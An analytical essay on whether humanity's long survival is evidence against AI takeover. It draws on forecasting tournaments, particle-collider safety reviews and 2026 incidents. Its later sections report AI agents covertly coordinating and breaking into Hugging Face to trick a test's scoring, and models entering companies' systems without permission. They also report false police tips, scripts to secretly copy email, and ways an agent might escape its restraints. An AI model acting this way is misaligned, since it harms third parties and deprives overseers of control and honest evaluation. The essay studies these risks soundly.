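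Resilience lowers q only if it changes who wins. It might if scattered groups could regroup and take back what they had lost, or hold out as the Mapuche did against Spain. But surviving in a remote valley takes different abilities from keeping control of armies, ports and power stations, and the record is mainly evidence of the ability to survive. Chimpanzees have survived alongside humans for as long as humans have existed, but they have no control over how much of their forest is cut down.

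In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. They accept part of the resilience argument, writing that because people are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not yet evidence that it could cause extinction. In their view, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to intervene, adapt or recover.

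Humanity could be permanently disempowered without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route in which people hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way of taking them back, perhaps while remaining alive and prosperous. An ability to survive famine would not prevent this. Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that delegation must end this way, since people may keep the right to overrule the systems and the means to replace them. Whether they do depends on institutions, and 300,000 years of avoiding extinction provide little evidence about that.

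### The 2022 forecasts for AI

The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Either figure could be low because forecasters doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive or because they thought we would survive it, so the forecasts combine r and q.

A survey after the tournament helps to separate the two. It asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or transform society just as much. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median rose from 0.225% in their original forecasts to 1%. Among the experts who answered, it rose from 2% to 6%. On the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts.

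The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without assuming AGI and about six times assuming it, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once AGI existed. The conditional figures are the closest the tournament came to an estimate of q, but a system that can replace human workers may not be able to defeat organised humanity, and the estimates are for extinction, which is narrower than disempowerment.

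Alexander points out that the experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there were good data about the past. He estimates from past centuries that a natural plague of this scale had about a 20% chance of occurring by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, both of which he considers reasonable given modern medicine. Their serious disagreements were about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes. We would expect this pattern if the record contains little evidence about these hazards and people have to rely on their priors.

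Some participants may have been using something like the robust-or-fragile model. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, reports in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that beliefs about different risks were correlated. He suggests that people may differ in how fragile or resilient they think the world is. The correlation does not establish that the risks themselves are linked, because a pessimistic person might overestimate all of them.

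One result favours the lower estimates. Because nobody could wait until 2100 to see who was right, the Institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI at 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of experts, just five people, put it at 0.24%. These figures deserve extra weight if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also more accurate about the distant future, but Hadshar cautions that there is too little evidence to know. The superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting one another, which may be easy for a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

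### The 2023 debate

The Institute's 2023 debate did little to bring its 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants closer. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%. The two groups' final answers did not overlap, ranging from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the worried participants.

The question was about an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if the world's population stayed below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not have counted. One worried participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think that a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe of this kind.

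Many of the sceptics argued that humanity is resilient and that killing everyone in a short time would be difficult. One of the most informative questions for them was whether, by 2030, top forecasters would expect a technology capable of causing extinction to exist by 2100. But resilience explains only part of the disagreement. The researchers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, an event that people in remote places could survive. The median sceptic said 1% and the median worried participant said 32%. The groups' final medians therefore differed by a factor of 32 on mass death, compared with about 170 on existential catastrophe. Different views about whether the survivors would last could account for only the remaining factor of about 5.

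The groups had started from opposite precedents, the sceptics from a world that usually changes slowly and the worried group from the animals that died out when humans arrived. One worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often such extinctions had happened. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary thought the sceptics had the easier task. In this reader's view, they could point out that nobody had ever built AGI, a fully automated supply chain or a technology deadly enough to kill everyone, while the worried group had to explain why the future would be different. Another reader replied that this was no excuse, because long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

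The second reader has a point about complicated arguments, but the precedent is weaker than the first reader suggests. The fact that nobody has built AGI is evidence about r, but the sceptics were not relying on AGI staying unbuilt. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, and the worried group's median was 88%. The sceptics needed a reason to expect people to survive such systems, and the absence of such systems in the past does not provide one.

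The sceptics were also much less confident that people would stay in charge. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Participants did not have to regard this outcome as bad, and some might have welcomed it. The year 2450 is only about four centuries away, a very short time compared with a 3,000-century record.

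A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. *Why They Disagree* (2026) reports a compatible result from a different method. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the arguments from interviews on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and an optimist, argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, replied in effect that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Both can accept the same history of countermeasures, because it consists entirely of failures from which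 people recovered.

### How the forecasts have fared

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows cover tests for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
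|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that later occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030.

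Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not occur. The sceptics' expectation of slow change is therefore a sensible default, but it failed on AI, where a prediction of no change would have missed all of the progress in the table.

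These errors are a reason to expect advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did in 2022, but they are not direct evidence about whether people would survive it. A superforecaster who now assumed AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate from 0.225% to about 1%. To reach the experts' 6%, they would also need a different view of what AGI would do, and nobody has yet been able to score the forecasters on that. The Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

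## Would the same reasoning excuse every fear of something new?

Every invention is unprecedented in some way. Nobody had flown in a jet airliner or eaten microwaved food until those technologies existed. If "the record does not apply" is a good answer to the survival inference, anyone who fears something new could apparently give the same answer, and no amount of past safety would count against the fear.

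The objection is especially strong for AI because no superhuman agent exists yet, so people who fear one can give it whatever properties their argument needs. When a sceptic points out that earlier technologies took decades to spread or that past alarms came to nothing, the worried side can reply that a superhuman agent would be different. If the sceptic names an obstacle, such as the time it takes to build factories, they can reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find a way round it. They can also dismiss the harmlessness of today's systems as evidence, since their prediction is about later ones, which leaves the sceptic no way to refute their premise.

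The arguments that would replace the survival record are also open to doubt. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery. If people can't agree on the causes of past events, they will probably do worse at deducing the behaviour of something nobody has seen.

The spread of electricity and telephones is a reasonable guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, and calling AI "different" is not enough reason to ignore that history. But electricity's failure to automate all intellectual work does not show that AI never will, since AI has a much clearer way to do it. Abstract argument may be poor evidence on questions like the chance of disempowerment, but history offers little evidence to use instead.

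The zero-exposure argument also does less to excuse fear of something new than the objection implies. It leaves every estimate of the loss probability q unchanged, so the survival record can't be used as evidence against low estimates any more than against high ones. Anyone who uses the argument to raise an estimate is misusing it. The objection does show that we need a way to tell when a claim of novelty is false.

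### Policy without a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) agree that no past event is similar enough to human extinction through AI to supply a frequency for estimating its probability. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is induction from past cases. This works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car insurance, where the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%. It works less well for political events such as a country leaving the euro. They think it fails for extinction through AI, because we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

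The second way is deduction from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to sizes nobody has seen. No comparable model exists for technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the numbers it produces guesses. In the 2022 tournament, the AI expert at the 75th percentile put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%, at least 100 times the estimate of the superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

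We could not use a good track record to decide whom to believe. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse forecaster. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare disasters enormously and still have an excellent record.

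Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions. But they argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess does not provide one. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their claim about reference classes is a matter of degree. Freitas-Groff found several usable classes, but they gave starting estimates for human extinction through AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Such a wide range supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim more than it refutes it. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones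 that arrive soon enough for the forecasts to be scored. Whether skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting extinction is still disputed, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

If they are right, the survival inference fails too, because it is also an inductive estimate, and low estimates are no more reliable than high ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is less even-handed. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, and even likely to increase the risk, if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader added that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a defensible principle of government but no reason to think the danger is small.

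### The approaching starship

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, argues that "it will be fine" does not follow from "nobody can predict this". He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction from AI is only one of many distant possibilities, and that we should go ahead with developing it.

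Alexander imagines that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Humanity has never been in this situation, so there is no base rate for how it ends, but the lack of one doesn't show that the ship is harmless.

Any base rate for the risk from AI depends on which past events are counted. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since it took up farming, and none killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk of about 100%. He overstates the second case, since specialists disagree even about whether this happened to the Neanderthals. Still, someone who prefers the inventions has to argue that AI resembles them more than it resembles a successor species, and the frequencies can't show that.

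He also rejects the idea that a danger must be unlikely because it is one possibility among many. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion. If killing us is one of a hundred such possibilities, that doesn't make its probability 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely and anyone could make the list longer.

The starship worries us because anyone who could build it could probably overpower us, and we don't know what they want. Being new isn't enough to make it frightening, since few people would worry about a comet of a colour no astronomer had ever seen. The example also doesn't show that unknown things are dangerous. Alexander put the chance of extinction through AI at 33%, but he says he reached that figure by thinking about the question at length, and the starship example would not support it.

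### Particle colliders

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, some people feared that it would create something able to consume the Earth, such as a microscopic black hole. What they feared seemed entirely new, and physicists checked whether it was.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that such collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some have far more energy than the LHC can produce. A cosmic-ray proton needs at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision when it hits a stationary target. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays at or above that energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to record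 about 10¹⁷ collisions in its planned lifetime.

The Earth has therefore been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has been through about a billion. For all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹.

The number of exposures E is therefore enormous for collisions at this energy. If each of the 100,000 programmes counts as a trial, the rule of three puts the chance that the next one destroys the Earth below 0.003%. This calculation needs no theory of what the collisions might create, but it assumes that the natural collisions match the artificial ones in every respect that affects the danger, which is not true for black holes.

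When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle, anything the collision creates keeps most of the ray's momentum and moves at nearly the speed of light. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel, so anything they create may move slowly. A fast black hole could pass through the Earth and out into space, while a slow one might stay and grow. So even if cosmic rays have made black holes here throughout the Earth's history, the Earth may never have been exposed to one that stayed.

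*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) analyzes this difference. Electrically charged black holes are the easier case because matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop charged black holes up to about half the maximum mass the LHC could create, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Both have survived, so the record is evidence against danger from charged black holes.

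An electrically neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity, so it might pass through the Earth or the Sun without stopping. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes. Any dangerous black holes that cosmic rays had created there would have consumed the stars from inside.

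The LHC could create black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at tiny distances, and how fast the black holes grew would depend on the number of dimensions. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. The table gives their approximate results for simple versions of the extra-dimension theories, and its dimension counts include time.

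| Total dimensions | Time to consume the Earth | Time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Thousands of years or less (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Up to 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so only the first row would matter to anyone on Earth. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which could not have lasted that long if that row described a real danger. For more complicated theories, Giddings and Mangano based their test on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar form. The Earth would be at risk within the Sun's lifetime only if this distance were above 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The white dwarfs rule out any distance above about 15 ångströms.

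The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a collision had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to record it. Using distant stars also avoids this problem, since people could have seen white dwarfs disappear and survived to report it.

Besides speed, the types of nuclei colliding needed checking. Another fear was that the LHC would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The best natural comparison was the Moon, which has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei in its surface directly. But the LHC also collides lead nuclei, which are much heavier than iron. Ellis and colleagues defended the comparison with results from an American collider, where collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass, followed the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei.

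The argument from the stars followed an earlier one about evaporation. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a critical examination of the safety reports, CERN's 2003 report relied on the theory that microscopic black holes evaporate almost instantly, while the 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays. *The Black Hole Case* also objects that the 2008 report, in claiming "no conceivable danger", went further than Giddings and Mangano had. They concluded that there was no risk "of any significance", which is nearly as strong. The change of argument was still an improvement, because no experiment had directly observed evaporation, although most physicists accept it.

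A result for one machine also doesn't automatically cover the next. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. Some cosmic rays exceed that energy too, but the new machine could make heavier black holes, which are harder to stop. They therefore had to recalculate how many the Earth would trap and what would happen to dense stars.

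### Setting fire to the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might ignite the air. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, called this "the ultimate catastrophe". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that he thought even Nazi rule would be better than taking the chance.

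The physicists could learn little from the Earth's history because they were worried about temperature. A nuclear bomb would make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and nobody knew of an earlier event on Earth that had done so. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released far more energy than any bomb, but an impact spreads its energy through a vast quantity of rock.

They relied on calculation instead. Fusion releases energy, and a fire would spread only if burning air gained energy faster than it lost it. Physicists had reasoned along similar lines before the first test, and in 1946, the year after it, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the comparison. Where measurements were missing, they made pessimistic assumptions, such as that colliding nitrogen nuclei reacted far more readily than was likely. They still found that losses to radiation "always overcompensate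 the gains", as quoted by Inside Science. In a very large fireball, light would carry off even more energy and stop the reaction.

The three physicists were less certain at the end of their report. They saw a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. A 1979 study at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times their natural amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

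Countries have now exploded about 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so there is also a record to go on. By the rule of three, that record alone would still allow a risk of up to 0.6% that each explosion would end the world, which nobody would accept. Most of the reassurance still comes from the physics.

One critic, the Nobel prizewinner Percy Bridgman, raised a fear in 1946 that was much harder to answer. He worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what might happen in completely new territory. Physicists could calculate whether a particular reaction would spread through water, but not the risk of something nobody had thought of, and that worry would apply to any experiment.

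### When novelty counts

A hazard's novelty weakens the survival record as evidence of safety when the factor that makes the hazard dangerous was absent in the past. Anyone applying this rule has to identify what would cause the harm and then check whether it was present before.

A difference between something new and what came before matters only if there is reason to think it changes the danger. The LHC's critics could have kept finding differences between its collisions and natural ones. For example, no cosmic ray had ever collided with anything inside a CERN detector. Giddings and Mangano ignored differences of that kind and spent nine months on speed, because speed affects whether a black hole stays in the Earth.

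The rule gives different answers for different fears about AI. Some people fear that AI will put clerks out of work or flood elections with propaganda. Much of this has happened before with other technologies, so the history of automation and propaganda is relevant evidence, and "AI is different" is a poor excuse for ignoring it. For the fear of losing control to a superhuman agent, the causal factor is that the agent's goals conflict with ours and it is more capable than organised humanity. Nothing in humanity's past clearly combined the two, so the record offers no reassurance about q.

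Anyone who thinks q is high must still give reasons, and a calculation like the one in 1946 may not be possible. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a formal model would need to test the common argument that almost any goal, if an extremely powerful agent pursued it without limit, would lead to human extinction. The paper compares this argument to the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be inaccurate and still test that claim, but it must include the Moon's motion.

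For the AI argument, the model would have to let the agent take apart almost anything in its surroundings, including whatever was meant to restrain it. The model couldn't just label some actions "help" and others "harm", because part of the argument is that people can't specify these precisely. It would also have to include at least one way for the agent to escape its restraints, such as manipulating people, copying itself or exploiting something its designers didn't know. Experts would still need to be able to find a strategy for the agent and prove that it was close to the best.

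Each requirement makes the model more complicated and therefore harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues take no side on whether AI would cause extinction, but they suggest that the process, if real, may be "invisible to current scientific methods". The physicists of 1946 had an easier problem because they understood the forces between nuclei well and could put an upper limit on what they had not measured. Nobody can yet do the same for the goals of a superhuman agent.

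## Do the AI agents of today count as exposures?

Nobody has built a superhuman agent, but AI companies now run *AI agents*, programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In 2026 some of these agents broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. If one of them had been more capable than organised humanity, the number of exposures E might no longer be zero, and the survival record might contain its first evidence about the loss probability q.

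None of them was that capable. This could change, because the agents are improving quickly.

### What current agents can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time human testers take to do it. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

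The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse than people on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent in a contest for control would face many problems like these, where nobody can check an answer straight away.

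Time horizons are hard to interpret even for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected attempts to cheat more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

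Agents are less reliable at real work than the headline figure suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that if an agent has to succeed 80% of the time, tasks can be up to about 16 minutes long for OpenAI's agents, after an adjustment for faulty tasks, and about 9 minutes for Google's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and none met its standard for employees.

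In some fields, however, the same models are extremely capable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger thresholds, according to the company's safety report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to reach the lower threshold, "High", for AI self-improvement. A superhuman agent would not have to be better than people at everything, and hacking might be one of the skills that decide a contest for control. But an agent that could break into a power company's computers would still need to keep the power on, find allies or replacements for the staff, and hold off every government that objected.

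AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic and, according to Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders cannot properly check this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster progress would raise the arrival rate r but would not change q.

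### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone, and many were mistakenly given impossible tasks. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records over six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system.

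The attack exposed some private data. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or disrupt the service.

Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes this to a misconfigured test and lists a similar case in May, when one of Google's Gemini models breached three companies. It also reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

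Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of these agents began probing Epoch AI's website for confidential records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that they sent 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours, along with 487 messages to Epoch's staff. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them.

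Some suspected incidents have nothing to do with AI. After outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations have pointed to technical faults, including a software bug and a router installation.

### How far they meet the four criteria

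Today's agents are non-human, but they are not more capable than humans overall. It is less clear whether their goals conflict with ours. In the Hugging Face attack, agents at OpenAI pursued a high test score by means that people had forbidden, which is a real but narrow conflict. There is no sign that they wanted power over people for its own sake. But an agent could also seek control to help it reach some other goal, and these agents did break into another company to get a high score.

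These agents had no real chance of winning a contest for control of humanity's future. They ran on computers that people owned and could switch off, and Hugging Face shut them out of its systems within days. Stuart Russell nevertheless describes such incidents as "significant loss of control events", because agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI may well have lost control of its agents for several days, but this is far short of humanity being disempowered.

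Humanity has therefore still had no exposure to a superhuman agent. The incidents can count only as partial evidence, as organisations and pathogens do.

### What the incidents measure

Some of these incidents have a known number of opportunities, so their rates can be calculated. Only the last row of the table would estimate q.

| Event | Times it happened | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
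| A UK test run included an unsanctioned action | 10 | 122 | 8% |
| An agent in OpenAI's July test joined the attack | About 700 | Tens of thousands | A few per cent at most |
| An agent already using the message board joined the attack | Over 480 | 533 | Over 90% |
| An exposure to a superhuman agent ended in disempowerment | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

With only 122 runs, the true rate in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The second and third rows describe the same attack, but their rates differ widely because most of the agents in the test never found the message board. How often AI agents break rules depends on the model, the task and what other agents are doing, so no single number can describe it.

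The incidents also provide some evidence about how people respond. On 4 July, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents caused an outage. Staff investigated, dealt with the weakness the agents had exploited and erased their messages to one another. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not detect the unusual activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

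Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. People eventually contained the attack, but it would be generous to credit that to the defenders' vigilance.

To see why none of this measures q, it helps to divide q into two parts. Leaving aside a gradual handover of power, in which no agent has to attack anyone,

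q = P(the agent tries to take control) × P(it succeeds, if it tries).

The incidents provide only weak evidence about the first part, because the agents were trying to pass a test. They provide almost none about the second, because the agents were far too weak to succeed. Similarly, a hospital could learn something about a patient's temper from how he behaves under sedation, but not whether the staff could restrain him when he was fully awake.

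### Are 1,200 copies 1,200 trials?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If every copy counted as a separate trial with a weight of 1%, 1,200 copies would amount to 12 exposures in a single week, and the absence of a loss would limit q to 22%. Counting the whole episode as one case with the same weight would leave the limit at 100%.

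Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to agree. They allow for it with an *effective sample size*,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of people interviewed and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0, one person's answer reveals nothing about another's. If ρ is 1, everyone in the group gives the same answer, and the second interview adds nothing to the first.

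The table applies this formula to copies of an AI model. The last column shows the upper bound on the chance of some harmful event if 1,200 copies have run without it. The bound is rough because it treats the effective sample size as a number of independent trials.

| Correlation between copies (ρ) | Effective size of 1,200 copies | Effective size of 1 million copies | 95% upper bound from 1,200 copies |
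|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1 million | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 100 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |

Even a small correlation between copies removes most of the evidence that extra copies would add. At a correlation of 0.1, a million copies provide no more evidence than ten independent trials, however many successful runs the company lists.

Nobody has measured ρ for the July agents, but it was probably high. They shared a model and a type of task, and they read one another's messages. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's data. But a few of the 533 did not join, so the copies did not all behave identically.

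How many trials to count also depends on the question. The 533 agents are a good sample for estimating how often this model joins an attack that other copies have begun, but a very poor one for estimating how AI models behave in general, since nearly all of them were the same model in the same situation.

The episode would count as at most one trial for q, because all the agents were on the same side of one contest. Extra copies can also make the opponent stronger. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

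### A safety record or a missing capability

Years of wide use without a disaster could be read as a growing safety record. People have given AI systems access to their email, code and company networks, and the worst incidents so far have been limited break-ins, mostly during tests. The main model in the July attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a summary that shares the joint report's title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

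People are also learning from the failures. OpenAI says its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the July attack. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can correct many problems while the agents are still weak. Naam's figures suggest they may have longer to do so than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, though he is writing about the agents' capabilities rather than their safety.

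On the other reading, AI agents already behave dangerously, and we have been safe only because they were not capable enough to do worse. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all entered systems without permission. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. The damage he described, hundreds of billions of dollars, would be a catastrophe but not necessarily the end of human control.

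The absence of a disaster does little to decide between these readings. Suppose there have been ten serious incidents, and in each the agents would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking lasting control if they had tried. The chance of getting through all ten without losing control is 100% if such agents never try, and about 99% (0.999¹⁰) if they always try. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up only 50.25% confident that agents never try. The less capable the agents were, the weaker the evidence our survival provides that they don't try to take control.

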